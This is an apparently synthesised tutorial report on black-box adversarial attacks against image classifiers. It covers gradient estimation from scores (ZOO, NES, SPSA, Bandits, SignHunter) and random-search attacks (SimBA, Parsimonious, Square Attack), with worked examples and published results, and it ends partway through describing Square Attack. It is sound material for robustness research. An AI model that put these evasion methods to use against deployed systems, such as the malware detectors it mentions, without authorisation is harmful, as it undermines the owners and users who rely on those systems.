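# Black-box attack algorithms that work across neural network architectures without gradients

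## What a black-box attack is and what "universal" means

In a black-box attack on a neural network, an attacker who cannot see the network's weights searches for a small change to an input that makes the network misclassify it. The attacker works from the answers the network returns, or from other networks that do the same task. In the standard case, the input is a photograph and the altered version looks the same to a person. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. They use black-box attacks to find out how vulnerable a deployed system is and to test models trained to resist manipulation.

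Adversarial examples are older than modern image recognition. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces them to work on linear spam filters in 2004 and to two groups who independently used gradients to construct them in 2013. A gradient here is a list with one number for each input value, giving the rate at which the network's error would change if that value moved slightly. Anyone with the network's weights can compute the gradient, but a black-box attacker doesn't have them, and the families of black-box attack differ mainly in how they work without it.

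### The problem the attacker solves

An image classifier takes an image $x$, which is a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 (one for each colour channel of each pixel), and returns $K$ scores, one for each class. The score for class $k$ is $f_k(x)$, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score. The scores may be probabilities, which sum to one, or logits, the raw numbers from which the network computes those probabilities.

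Suppose the network correctly assigns $x$ to class $y$. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, define an adversarial example for $x$ as a point $\hat{x}$ that satisfies

$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad \|\hat{x} - x\|_p \leq \epsilon, \qquad \hat{x} \in [0,1]^d.$$

The attack must make a small change to an image so that the model labels it wrongly, and the result must still be a valid image. The change counts as small if its $l_p$ norm is at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation radius. The $l_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, and the $l_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

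The two norms permit quite different attacks. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Andriushchenko and colleagues allow a radius of 0.05 in the $l_\infty$ norm and 5 in the $l_2$ norm. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Under the $l_\infty$ limit, an attacker can change every number by 0.05, for a total Euclidean length of about 19. An $l_2$ radius of 5, spread evenly, changes each number by only 0.013, but the attacker can concentrate nearly all of the change in one small patch. Success rates are therefore hard to interpret without the norm and radius.

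To search, the attacker needs a quantity to push down. The usual choice is the margin loss, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score:

$$L(\hat{x}) = f_y(\hat{x}) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(\hat{x}).$$

The attack minimises $L$ over all valid images within the radius. The image is classified correctly while $L$ is positive and misclassified once $L$ is negative. In this untargeted attack, any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular class $t$ and instead minimises $\max_{k \neq t} f_k(\hat{x}) - f_t(\hat{x})$.

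The example below uses a classifier with three classes and a photograph of a cat. The scores are invented, and each row after the first gives those for a further altered version of the photograph.

| Image | Cat | Dog | Fox | Label | Untargeted loss | Loss with fox as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | cat | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Version A | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.11 | cat | 0.07 | 0.37 |
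| Version B | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.11 | dog | −0.05 | 0.36 |
| Version C | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 | fox | −0.07 | −0.04 |

An untargeted attack ends at version B. A targeted attack aimed at "fox" has made little progress at that point, because nearly all the score that "cat" lost went to "dog". This is why targeted attacks are generally harder, and why results for the two goals should not be averaged together. If the network returned logits instead of probabilities, the losses would have different values but the same signs.

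Version A matters most to an attacker who sees only labels. The loss has dropped from 0.30 to 0.07, but the label is still "cat", so this attacker can't tell that any progress has been made. Attacks that use only labels usually start with an image that the network already gets wrong, perhaps one that looks nothing like the cat, and move it towards the original. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, writes this as minimising the distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while keeping $\hat{x}$ misclassified.

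### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and computes gradients directly. Vassilev and colleagues also recognise gray-box attacks, where the attacker might know the architecture but not the weights. A black-box attacker may see all the scores, only the label, or nothing at all before submitting the final image.

All of these situations occur in practice. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, gives the example of someone who writes malware to evade a detector on a victim's machine and cannot test it first. At the other extreme, a model may run on the attacker's own hardware inside an encrypted enclave, which hides the weights but allows unlimited queries. Commercial services fall between the two, with fees and rate limits.

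Some services return scores for only the top few classes. Suya and colleagues adapted existing methods to this case and got the best results so far, but attacks that see only the label still did better. An attacker can always ignore the extra scores, so having them can't make the attack harder. Label-only attacks probably do better because researchers have worked much harder on that problem, so the success rate of today's algorithms shouldn't be taken as a measure of the value of the information they use.

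Score-based and decision-based attacks are both query-based, although people often contrast "score-based" with "query-based". Score-based attacks use the scores the target model returns, while decision-based attacks use only its label. Transfer-based attacks are built on another model instead. Zheng and colleagues organise the field this way, dividing attacks into query-based (score-based and decision-based) and transfer-based. Other recent papers flatten the scheme. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) and *Contract And Conquer* (2026) both list score-based, decision-based and transfer-based attacks side by side, while *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) divides black-box attacks into score-based and decision-based and leaves out transfer.

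A transfer attack starts from a surrogate, a model the attacker has full access to. The attacker runs a white-box attack on the surrogate and submits the resulting example to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines transfer attacks strictly, allowing no queries to the target while the attacker builds the example. But some attackers train the surrogate on the target's outputs, and Suya and colleagues classify methods that combine surrogates with queries separately, as hybrid attacks. The query count for a hybrid attack doesn't include the resources needed to get the surrogate.

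NIST is revising its terminology. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft dated 9 November, classifies attacks by the kind of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft builds on the earlier NIST series, and the detailed definitions for classifiers are those in the March 2025 edition. That edition defines "evasion" as altering the input to a model after training, and "poisoning" as tampering with the training itself. It divides black-box evasion into two main classes, score-based and decision-based, and covers transferability under a separate heading. In NIST's vocabulary, this report covers black-box evasion attacks, whose objective is an integrity violation, meaning a wrong prediction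 rather than a service outage or a leak of private data.

### Three things called universal

The word "universal" has at least three uses in this literature, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

A universal procedure is a single attack algorithm that succeeds on many architectures with the same settings. It computes a new perturbation for each image and each target model.

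A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that fools a network on many different images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, introduced the term. They look for a vector $v$, no longer than a set limit, such that

$$\mathbb{P}_{x}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \geq 1 - \delta,$$

where $\hat{k}(x)$ is the predicted label and $\delta$ is the share of images on which the pattern may fail. Once someone has computed $v$, attacking a new image takes one addition.

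A transferable adversarial example is an altered image that fools networks other than the one the attacker built it on. The same alteration may not work on any other image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues distinguish transferability from universality, which means that a single perturbation works on many images, though a perturbation can have both properties to some degree. The perturbation they computed for VGG-19 changed the label of 77.8% of validation images on that network and of 53.6% to 73.5% on five others. They called such perturbations "doubly universal". The one they computed for GoogLeNet transferred less well, changing 78.9% of labels on its own network and at most 46.2% on the others.

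None of these properties guarantees the others. A procedure could defeat every network by finding a different perturbation each time, even if no perturbation worked on a second network or a second image. A pattern that works on six networks may have come from an algorithm that needs the full weights of one of them, as the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues does. The rest of this report focuses on the universal procedure and discusses the other two properties where an attack uses them.

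### What a fair test requires

A claim that an attack is universal is only as strong as the range of conditions it was tested under. The settings must stay fixed across those conditions, because an attack retuned for each network is really a family of attacks. Square Attack, which repeatedly alters random square regions of an image, has one free parameter, the initial share of the image to alter in a step. Andriushchenko and colleagues set it to 0.05 for all three of their ImageNet networks under the $l_\infty$ norm. Against robust models on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used 0.8, along with twice as many queries and 50 restarts. The ImageNet result is therefore evidence that one fixed procedure works across three networks, while the MNIST result supports the weaker claim that the same idea works elsewhere after adjustment.

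The architectures have to differ in ways that could affect the attack. Those three ImageNet networks, Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, are all convolutional: they slide small filters across the image. The attack's designers justified its use of squares partly by how these filters work. Success on these networks doesn't show whether the attack works on a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. Zheng and colleagues include a transformer, ViT-B/16, among their targets for this kind of comparison.

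Finally, an evaluation should state the norm, the radius, and the query budget, which was 10,000 queries for each of 1,000 images in the ImageNet tests of Square Attack. Competing attacks should also have the same access. Suya and colleagues found papers that compared a new attack with older ones that had less information. In one case, when they gave the older attack surrogate models too, the claim that the newer attack was better no longer held.

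The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack succeeds within its limits. Researchers normally attack only inputs that the model originally classified correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation within the radius. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 630 of those 900. The attack success rate is 70%. The model still classifies 270 of the 1,000 images correctly, so its true robust accuracy is at most 27%. It could be far lower, because a better attack may succeed on some of those 270 images, and as *Contract And Conquer* points out, black-box attacks generally come with no guarantee of success.

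That difference between surviving an attack and being robust matters most for models with defences. Adversarial training, the best-known defence, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels. Vassilev and colleagues count it among the few defences that have held up, though it slows training and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Gradient masking, by contrast, makes the model's gradients useless to an attacker but leaves misclassified inputs nearby, so an attack that follows gradients fails and the model looks robust when it isn't. A black-box attack that estimates gradients from scores can fail in the same way, even though it doesn't use the model's weights.

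Nearly all the evidence on these questions comes from image classifiers, which both Suya and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues describe as the most widely studied case. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so a small radius has a clear meaning for images. A sentence changes by whole words, and an altered program still has to run, so results about a radius of 0.05 do not carry over to text or programs without a new definition of a small change.

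## Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who sees scores can estimate a gradient by changing the image slightly, querying the model, and measuring how much the loss changes. The attacks in this section use this estimate in an ordinary white-box attack, in place of the true gradient, which the attacker can't compute. They date from 2017 to 2020, and many others have followed. Zheng and colleagues implemented 29 query-based attacks for their benchmark. The early attacks are still the simplest way to see why estimating a gradient takes many queries and how an attack can use fewer.

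### One number at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, measured the gradient one coordinate at a time. ZOO (short for zeroth order optimization, meaning optimisation without derivatives) raises a single number in the image by a tiny amount $h$ and queries the model, then lowers it by $h$ and queries again. The estimate for the $i$-th number is

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

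where $e_i$ is a change of one in the $i$-th number and zero everywhere else. The error shrinks with the square of $h$, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.0001.

Estimating one gradient at two queries per number takes 301,056 queries for a 224×224 colour image, which has 150,528 numbers. An attacker who reuses the loss of the unaltered image needs only one query per number, plus one for that image, or 150,529 in total. At two queries per number, 10,000 queries would cover about 3% of one gradient, and a white-box attack may need hundreds of gradients.

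ZOO, the attack by Chen and colleagues, estimates only part of the gradient at a time. It picks 128 values in the perturbation at random, uses 256 queries to estimate the gradient for them, updates them and picks again. On large images, it searches for a coarse perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to fit, which leaves 3,072 values to find across the three colour channels. ZOO minimises the squared Euclidean size of the perturbation plus a multiple of the loss, rather than fixing a perturbation radius.

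In an untargeted test on Inception v3, ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of 150 ImageNet photographs, with a limit of 1,500 steps, or 384,000 queries, per image. Its changes had an average Euclidean length of 1.20, compared with 0.37 for a white-box attack. Chen and colleagues also tried one deliberately hard targeted attack, which was to make the network label a bagel as a "grand piano". The network initially gave "bagel" 97% confidence and "grand piano" 0.0006%. ZOO first succeeded at step 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, but failed without the schedule that moved it from the coarse grid to finer ones.

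### Random directions

The alternative is to change every number at once. Let $u$ be a random direction, with one entry for each number in the image. Two queries, at $x + hu$ and $x - hu$, give the slope of the loss along $u$. The attacker multiplies that slope by $u$ and averages the results over $q$ directions:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} \frac{L(x + h u_j) - L(x - h u_j)}{2h}\, u_j.$$

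Each slope mixes the effects of all the pixels, but multiplying it by the entries of $u$ and averaging over many random directions separates them. The slope along $u$ is approximately $u_1 g_1 + u_2 g_2 + \dots + u_d g_d$, where $g$ is the true gradient. Multiplying by $u_1$ gives $u_1^2 g_1$ plus terms such as $u_1 u_2 g_2$. If the entries of $u$ are independent, with mean zero and variance one, the mixed terms average to zero and $g_1$ remains. The same holds for every other entry.

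Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, drew the directions from a Gaussian distribution. Their attack is called NES after natural evolution strategies, the existing derivative-free optimisation technique it is based on. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), a 1992 method in which every entry of $u$ is either 1 or −1.

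Suppose an image $x$ consists of three numbers, the true gradient is $(3, -1, 2)$, the loss at $x$ is 0.30 and $h$ is 0.01. The attacker runs two SPSA probes, each using two queries.

| Probe $u$ | Loss at $x + hu$ | Loss at $x - hu$ | Slope along $u$ | Slope times $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1, −1, 1) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 6 | (6, −6, 6) |

The average of the last column is $(3, -3, 3)$. Its cosine with the true gradient is $18/(\sqrt{14}\sqrt{27})$, or about 0.93, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The first probe contributed nothing because it happened to be perpendicular to the gradient.

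The attack then takes a step that lowers the loss. Under an $l_\infty$ limit, NES uses only the signs of the estimate:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat{g}_t)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any number outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. In the example, all three signs are correct, so a step of 0.02 lowers the loss from 0.30 to 0.18, as it would with the true gradient. Neither formula involves the network's architecture, which makes this method a natural candidate for a universal procedure. The attacker still has to choose $h$, $\eta$ and $q$.

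Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted NES attacks on Inception v3 with the same settings for every image. They used 1,000 images, a random target class for each, an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.05 and a limit of a million queries per image. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries.

Uesato and colleagues compared the three estimators on a ResNet-50 with 75% accuracy, allowing 300 steps and an $l_\infty$ radius of 2 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. With 256 difference estimates per step, SPSA reduced accuracy to 29%, NES to 30% and ZOO to 72%. With 2,048 per step, the figures were 2%, 2% and 43%. They tested only 100 images and ran ZOO without its coarse grid, but changing all the pixels together clearly mattered far more than the distribution of the random directions, which made little difference. This is probably because an $l_\infty$ limit lets the attacker change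 every pixel, but measuring 256 coordinates gives no information about the rest, so a coordinate attack leaves them unchanged and most of the allowed perturbation unused.

### Why high dimension hurts

Three numbers are easy to cover with two probes. On a real image the estimate is far worse. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to one another, so $q$ of them measure the part of the gradient that lies in a $q$-dimensional slice of the space. On average that slice contains a share $q/d$ of the gradient's squared length. The cosine is the square root of this share:

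$$\cos(\hat{g}, g) \approx \sqrt{q/d} \qquad \text{when } q \text{ is much smaller than } d.$$

With 100 directions and an input of 150,528 numbers, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.026, so the two are nearly perpendicular. This estimate takes 200 queries, and doubling the cosine takes four times as many.

Processing the same measurements differently won't improve the gradient estimate much. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) compared NES with least squares, the standard way to recover an unknown vector from too few measurements. It proved that least squares is optimal in a statistical sense if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand, and that NES gives nearly the same answer. The paper's explicit bound on the difference is very loose. For 100 queries on an ImageNet-sized input, it allows a gap of 1.25 times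 the gradient's squared length, although the gap can't exceed the squared length itself. The two estimates are still close because their formulas differ only in a correction for overlap between the directions, and the directions hardly overlap in high dimension.

### Why weak estimates still make progress

An estimate with a cosine of 0.026 still points slightly downhill, and the attack takes many steps. The useful parts of those steps add up because they point the same way, while the errors largely cancel because they point in unrelated directions. If the gradient stayed constant, the sum of 50 such steps, using 10,000 queries in total, would have a cosine of about 0.18. In the targeted NES attacks, each estimate used at most 50 directions on an image of 268,203 numbers, so the typical cosine was 0.014 or less, yet nearly all of the attacks succeeded.

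The $l_\infty$ norm also helps, because a step that moves every pixel by a small amount is long in Euclidean terms. A rough calculation shows how much. If the entries of the gradient and the errors in the estimate both follow a bell curve, a single sign step of size $\epsilon$ lowers the loss by about

$$0.8\,\epsilon\sqrt{q}\,\|g\|_2.$$

The dimension $d$ cancels out because a larger image makes the estimate worse but lengthens the permitted step by the same factor. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $q = 100$, the loss drops as much as it would from moving a distance of 0.4 straight down the gradient. The white-box attack in Chen and colleagues' experiment needed an average distance of only 0.37 to fool Inception v3. The calculation is optimistic because the loss doesn't fall in a straight line over such a long step, so real attacks take shorter steps and measure again. Still, it may explain why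 they can succeed with far fewer queries than the image has numbers. Under an $l_2$ limit, the permitted step doesn't grow with the image. A step of length 5 with a cosine of 0.026 lowers the loss only as much as moving 0.13 straight down the gradient, and less on a larger image.

Ilyas and colleagues tested how accurate a gradient an attack needs by deliberately corrupting the true one. For each image, they kept the correct sign for a random 20% of the gradient's coordinates, gave the rest random signs, and took one step of 0.05. About 60% of the signs were therefore correct, since half of the random ones were right by chance. More than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images were misclassified. An estimate from 100 random directions gets only about 51% of the signs right, so a score-based attack has to accumulate many such estimates.

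### Sharing values over tiles and across steps

The optimality result applies to an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance, but in practice an attacker knows quite a lot. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues identified two regularities in the gradient and used them to build an attack called Bandits.

Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can divide the image into square tiles and use a single value per colour for each tile. Tiles of $k$ by $k$ pixels reduce the number of unknowns by a factor of $k^2$. This raises the typical cosine between the estimated and true gradients by a factor of $k$, minus any loss from averaging. Ilyas and colleagues used tiles of 6 by 6 pixels. On the 224-by-224-pixel image, 100 directions would then give a cosine of up to 0.15 instead of 0.026.

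The gradient also changes slowly as the attack proceeds. During an NES attack, the gradients at successive steps had a cosine of about 0.9. NES discards each estimate after one step, while Bandits keeps a running estimate $v$ and corrects it with every pair of queries. It measures the loss at two points, $x + h(v + \delta u)$ and $x + h(v - \delta u)$, where $u$ is a random direction and $\delta$ sets how much the probes differ from $v$. The difference between the two losses shows whether to shift $v$ towards $u or away from it. After each correction, the attack moves the image one step according to $v$. The name comes from bandit problems, in which a player learns only the result of the action they chose.

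On Inception v3, with an $l_\infty$ limit and 10,000 queries per image, NES failed on 22.2% of images. Carrying the estimate across steps reduced this to 11.6%, and adding the tiles reduced it to 4.6%. The average number of queries in successful attacks fell from 1,735 to 1,117, even though Bandits also succeeded on harder images. On the images where NES succeeded, Bandits averaged 703 queries.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the settings on Inception v3 and then reused them on two other networks, so the results are a small test of whether the attacks work across architectures. The table gives the share of images on which each attack failed.

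| Network | NES, $l_\infty$ | Bandits, $l_\infty$ | NES, $l_2$ | Bandits, $l_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 22.2% | 4.6% | 34.4% | 15.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 10.4% | 3.4% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| VGG-16 | 10.5% | 8.4% | 11.6% | 17.2% |

Both attacks work on all three networks without retuning, but the advantage of Bandits is less consistent. It is small on ResNet-50 under the $l_2$ limit, and on VGG-16 Bandits fails more often than the simpler attack. The tile size may suit some of these convolutional networks better than others.

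### Estimating only the signs

Under an $l_\infty$ limit, the attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry. In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) proposed searching for the signs directly. They called the attack SignHunter and published the final version of the paper as *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks* (2020).

SignHunter starts by guessing every sign, for example all positive. It flips all the signs, queries the model, and keeps the flip if the attack's loss improves. It then does the same with the first half of the signs, the second half, each quarter, and so on down to single signs. With the earlier gradient of $(3, -1, 2)$ and a starting guess of $(1, 1, 1)$, the slope along the guess is 4, and the search runs as follows.

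| Signs flipped | New guess | Slope along it | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | (−1, −1, −1) | −4 | No |
| First two | (−1, −1, 1) | 0 | No |
| Third | (1, 1, −1) | 0 | No |
| First | (−1, 1, 1) | −2 | No |
| Second | (1, −1, 1) | 6 | Yes |
| Third | (1, −1, −1) | 2 | No |

The search finds the correct signs after seven queries, including one for the starting guess. ZOO could measure the whole gradient of this three-number image in six. SignHunter needs fewer queries than ZOO when it can flip large blocks together. Suppose all the gradient entries have the same size and the starting guess is right for the first half of the image and wrong for the second. SignHunter then finds every sign in three queries, however large the image is.

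If the search runs to the end and the probes measure the slopes accurately, SignHunter does at least as well as the fast gradient sign method, a white-box attack that takes one step along the signs of the true gradient. Running to the end takes about $2d$ queries, where $d$ is how many numbers the image contains, or more if $d$ is not a power of two. For a 224-pixel image, it takes 524,288. Ten thousand queries narrow the search to blocks of a few dozen numbers, but it rarely needs to go that far in practice. On Inception v3, the average successful $l_\infty$ attack took 579 queries, when the blocks still contained several hundred numbers. Consecutive numbers in a stored image usually belong to neighbouring pixels, so these blocks probably benefit from the same local similarity as the tiles in Bandits, although Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly say the attack uses no such prior knowledge.

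SignHunter has no settings to tune. It probes at the full radius $\epsilon$, so during the first pass each query is also a candidate adversarial example. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly compared it with older attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, with 10,000 queries per image. Under the $l_\infty$ limit on ImageNet, it failed on 2% of images, against 7% for Bandits and 26% for NES. Under the $l_2$ limit, it failed on 23%, against 11% for Bandits. SignHunter changes every input value by the same amount, so it can't concentrate the change in some of them, as an $l_2$ limit allows.

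Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly report that SignHunter is 3.8 times less prone to failure than the earlier attacks, averaged over three datasets and two norms. SignHunter's mean failure rate is 9.5%, compared with 36% for the best older attack in each setting. Nearly all of the advantage comes from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On ImageNet, the mean failure rate over the two norms is 12.5% for SignHunter and 9% for Bandits. The older attacks may also have been poorly tuned for the small images. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tuned those attacks on an artificial loss function, and with the resulting settings Bandits failed on 95% of CIFAR-10 images under the $l_\infty$ limit. The evidence for SignHunter is therefore strong for $l_\infty$ attacks but weak for $l_2$ attacks on large images.

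### Flat, rounded and noisy scores

All of these methods depend on small differences between scores, and they fail when those differences disappear. This can happen when a network assigns the correct class a probability close to one, because that probability barely moves as the image changes. Chen and colleagues instead used the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities, which equals the difference between the logits and doesn't flatten out in the same way. This works only if the model returns enough digits, since the logarithm is useless once a small probability has been rounded to zero. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues also found that a change of variables in the attack itself made the estimated gradients vanish for pixels close to pure black or white.

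Rounding can hide the slope. Suppose the loss at $x$ is 0.300 and a pair of probes gives 0.302 and 0.298. If the service rounds to two decimal places, both come back as 0.30 and the measured slope is zero. Most other probes of that size will also return 0.30, so averaging more probes doesn't help. The attacker needs a larger $h$, but then the estimate describes the loss over a wider region and may miss its slope at $x$. Ilyas and colleagues treat the probe size as a setting to tune for this reason. SignHunter, which always probes at the full radius, should be less affected by rounding than NES, whose probes changed each pixel by about 0.001.

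Comparing scores at separate points can also help when a model has no useful gradient. Uesato and colleagues attacked an ImageNet model that compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. The compression involves rounding, so even someone who holds the weights can't compute a useful gradient for the complete system. Adversarial examples built on the undefended network left the model with 15% accuracy. SPSA, which uses only score comparisons, reduced it to zero. Averaging over many random probes smooths out the small jumps that rounding creates, provided that the final scores still vary.

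Noise in the scores does more damage when the probes are small, because the formula divides the noise by $h$ along with the signal. For a gradient of length 2, probes with $h = 0.001$, and random errors of about 0.01 in each returned loss, the true slope along a random direction is typically about 2, while the error in the measured slope is about 7. The cosine falls to roughly a quarter of its value, from 0.026 to 0.007 in the earlier example, and the attacker needs about 13 times as many queries to compensate. Some defences add noise to their scores to degrade the attacker's estimates in this way.

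## Random search on scores

Like SignHunter, random search keeps a change only if the loss improves, but it picks each change at random. Rastrigin introduced the technique in 1963 as a general optimisation method, and as an attack it has four steps:

1. Start from an altered image within the radius and query its loss.
2. Propose a random change, and clip the result so that it stays a valid image within the radius.
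3. Query the model on the result.
4. Keep the change if the loss fell, and discard it otherwise. Repeat from step 2 until the loss drops below zero or the query budget runs out.

If the current loss is 0.30 and the next four proposals give 0.34, 0.29, 0.31 and 0.22, the attack keeps the second and fourth because each lowers the loss. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) presents this loop as the general form of score-based attack. Gradient estimators also fit this form, but they use several queries to construct each proposal.

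The loop only compares two losses, so it needs no probe size $h$ and never divides by a small number. Proposals can also be large, which makes rounded scores less of an obstacle. Noise remains a problem because the attack stores its best loss so far. If noise makes the stored loss too low, the attack rejects real improvements until a reading falls below it.

The search depends heavily on how proposals are chosen, because a step in a purely random direction is mostly wasted. The attacks below differ mainly in how they find better proposals.

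### One direction at a time

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) proposed SimBA, one of the simplest versions. The attacker fixes a set of mutually perpendicular unit vectors. SimBA draws one at random, without replacement, adds a step of size $\eta$ along it, and keeps the step if the probability of the correct class falls. If not, it tries the opposite direction, and if that fails too, it draws another vector. On average, each vector takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries.

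Because the directions are perpendicular, the attacker knows in advance that $T$ accepted steps of size $\eta$ will produce a perturbation with a Euclidean length of exactly $\eta\sqrt{T}$, apart from any clipping. Guo and colleagues used a step size of 0.2, so 625 accepted steps give a length of 5.

"Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks" tests SimBA with two sets of directions. In the first, each direction is one colour of one pixel. In the second, each direction is a wave pattern across the image, and SimBA starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, untargeted attacks took a median of 944 queries with single pixels and 582 with waves. In targeted attacks, the medians were 7,038 and 4,854, but the wave version failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them. Restricting the directions speeds up the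 search on most images but can exclude the changes that some images need.

These figures come from attacks without a fixed perturbation radius. Under an $l_2$ limit of 5, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that SimBA's success rate levels off once the perturbation reaches the limit. With steps of 0.2 and nearly every wave direction accepted, it reaches the limit after roughly 900 queries. Later steps can't correct earlier ones because they are perpendicular to them.

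The original success rates may also be hard to reproduce. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026) reran the published code for the wave version on ImageNet in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*. The attack succeeded on 86.9% of images, compared with 97.8% in the original paper, and took more queries. They suspect a mismatch in the set-up, such as a different sample of images.

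### Searching only the corners

Under an $l_\infty$ limit, the permitted perturbations form a cube in $d$ dimensions. At each corner, every number in the image has changed by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, searched only these corners. If the loss were a linear function of the image, its lowest value within the cube would always lie at a corner. Real losses are not linear, but when Moon and colleagues ran a white-box attack to convergence on CIFAR-10, most of the changes it found were also $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$.

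The attacker now has to choose which numbers to raise and which to lower. There are $2^d$ combinations, far too many to try, so the Parsimonious attack builds one greedily. It starts with every number lowered, measures how much the attack would gain from raising each one, and raises the one with the largest gain. Because measuring every gain again after each change would take too many queries, it keeps a ranked list of the gains it last measured and rechecks only the top entry. If that gain is still larger than the next one on the list, the attack raises that number. Otherwise, it puts the entry back in the list with its new value.

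This shortcut finds the true best entry only if gains shrink as the attack raises more numbers, a property called submodularity. Moon and colleagues showed that attack losses don't always have it. In their two-pixel example, raising the second pixel gains 0.57 on its own but 1.43 after the attack has raised the first. The method is therefore a heuristic, though greedy search generally reached losses comparable to the white-box attack's on 100 CIFAR-10 images.

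To save queries, the Parsimonious attack starts with large square blocks and raises or lowers all the pixels in a block together. After one pass that raises blocks and another that lowers some of them again, it splits every block into four and repeats. On Inception v3, with a perturbation radius of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, it failed on 1.5% of images and averaged 722 queries. Zheng and colleagues list it with SimBA and Square Attack under "random search methods", although it picks blocks by measured gain rather than at random.

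### Square Attack step by step

Square Attack also searches the corners of the cube, but without a fixed grid. It remains a standard baseline, and *Random Logit Scaling*, from July 2026, describes it as very powerful and query-efficient.

The $l_\infty$ version starts by covering the image with one-pixel-wide vertical stripes. Each stripe changes the red, green and blue values by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, chosen at random for each colour. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes because they found convolutional networks particularly sensitive to them. On VGG-16, the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

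Each iteration then costs one query:

1. Take the current side length $h$ from a fixed schedule.
2. Pick a random position where an $h$ by $h$ square fits inside the image.
3. For each colour channel, pick a random sign and add $+2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ to every number in the square.
4. Clip each number to within $\epsilon$ of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Query the model, and keep the new image if the margin loss is lower than the best so far.

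The combination of $2\epsilon$ and clipping is less odd than it looks. The table follows single numbers in the image with $\epsilon = 0.05$.

| Original | Current | Change | Before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | +0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.10 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.98 | 0.93 | +0.10 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

Each new square overwrites the existing perturbation with the chosen sign in each channel, which amounts to painting the square in one of eight colours. Every value in the perturbation stays at the edge of its permitted range, so each candidate uses as much of the radius as it can. A later square can also paint over an earlier one, so the attack can undo a mistake that SimBA would have to keep.

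The squares shrink as the attack proceeds. The attacker sets the initial value of $p$, the share of the image that one square covers, and each square's side is $\sqrt{p}$ times the width of the image, rounded to the nearest pixel. For an image 224 pixels wide and $p = 0.05$, the side is $0.2236 \times 224 = 50.09$, or 50 pixels. With 10,000 queries, the attack halves $p$ eight times.

| From iteration | Share of image | Side in pixels |
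|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 50 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 200 | 0.63% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.31% | 13 |
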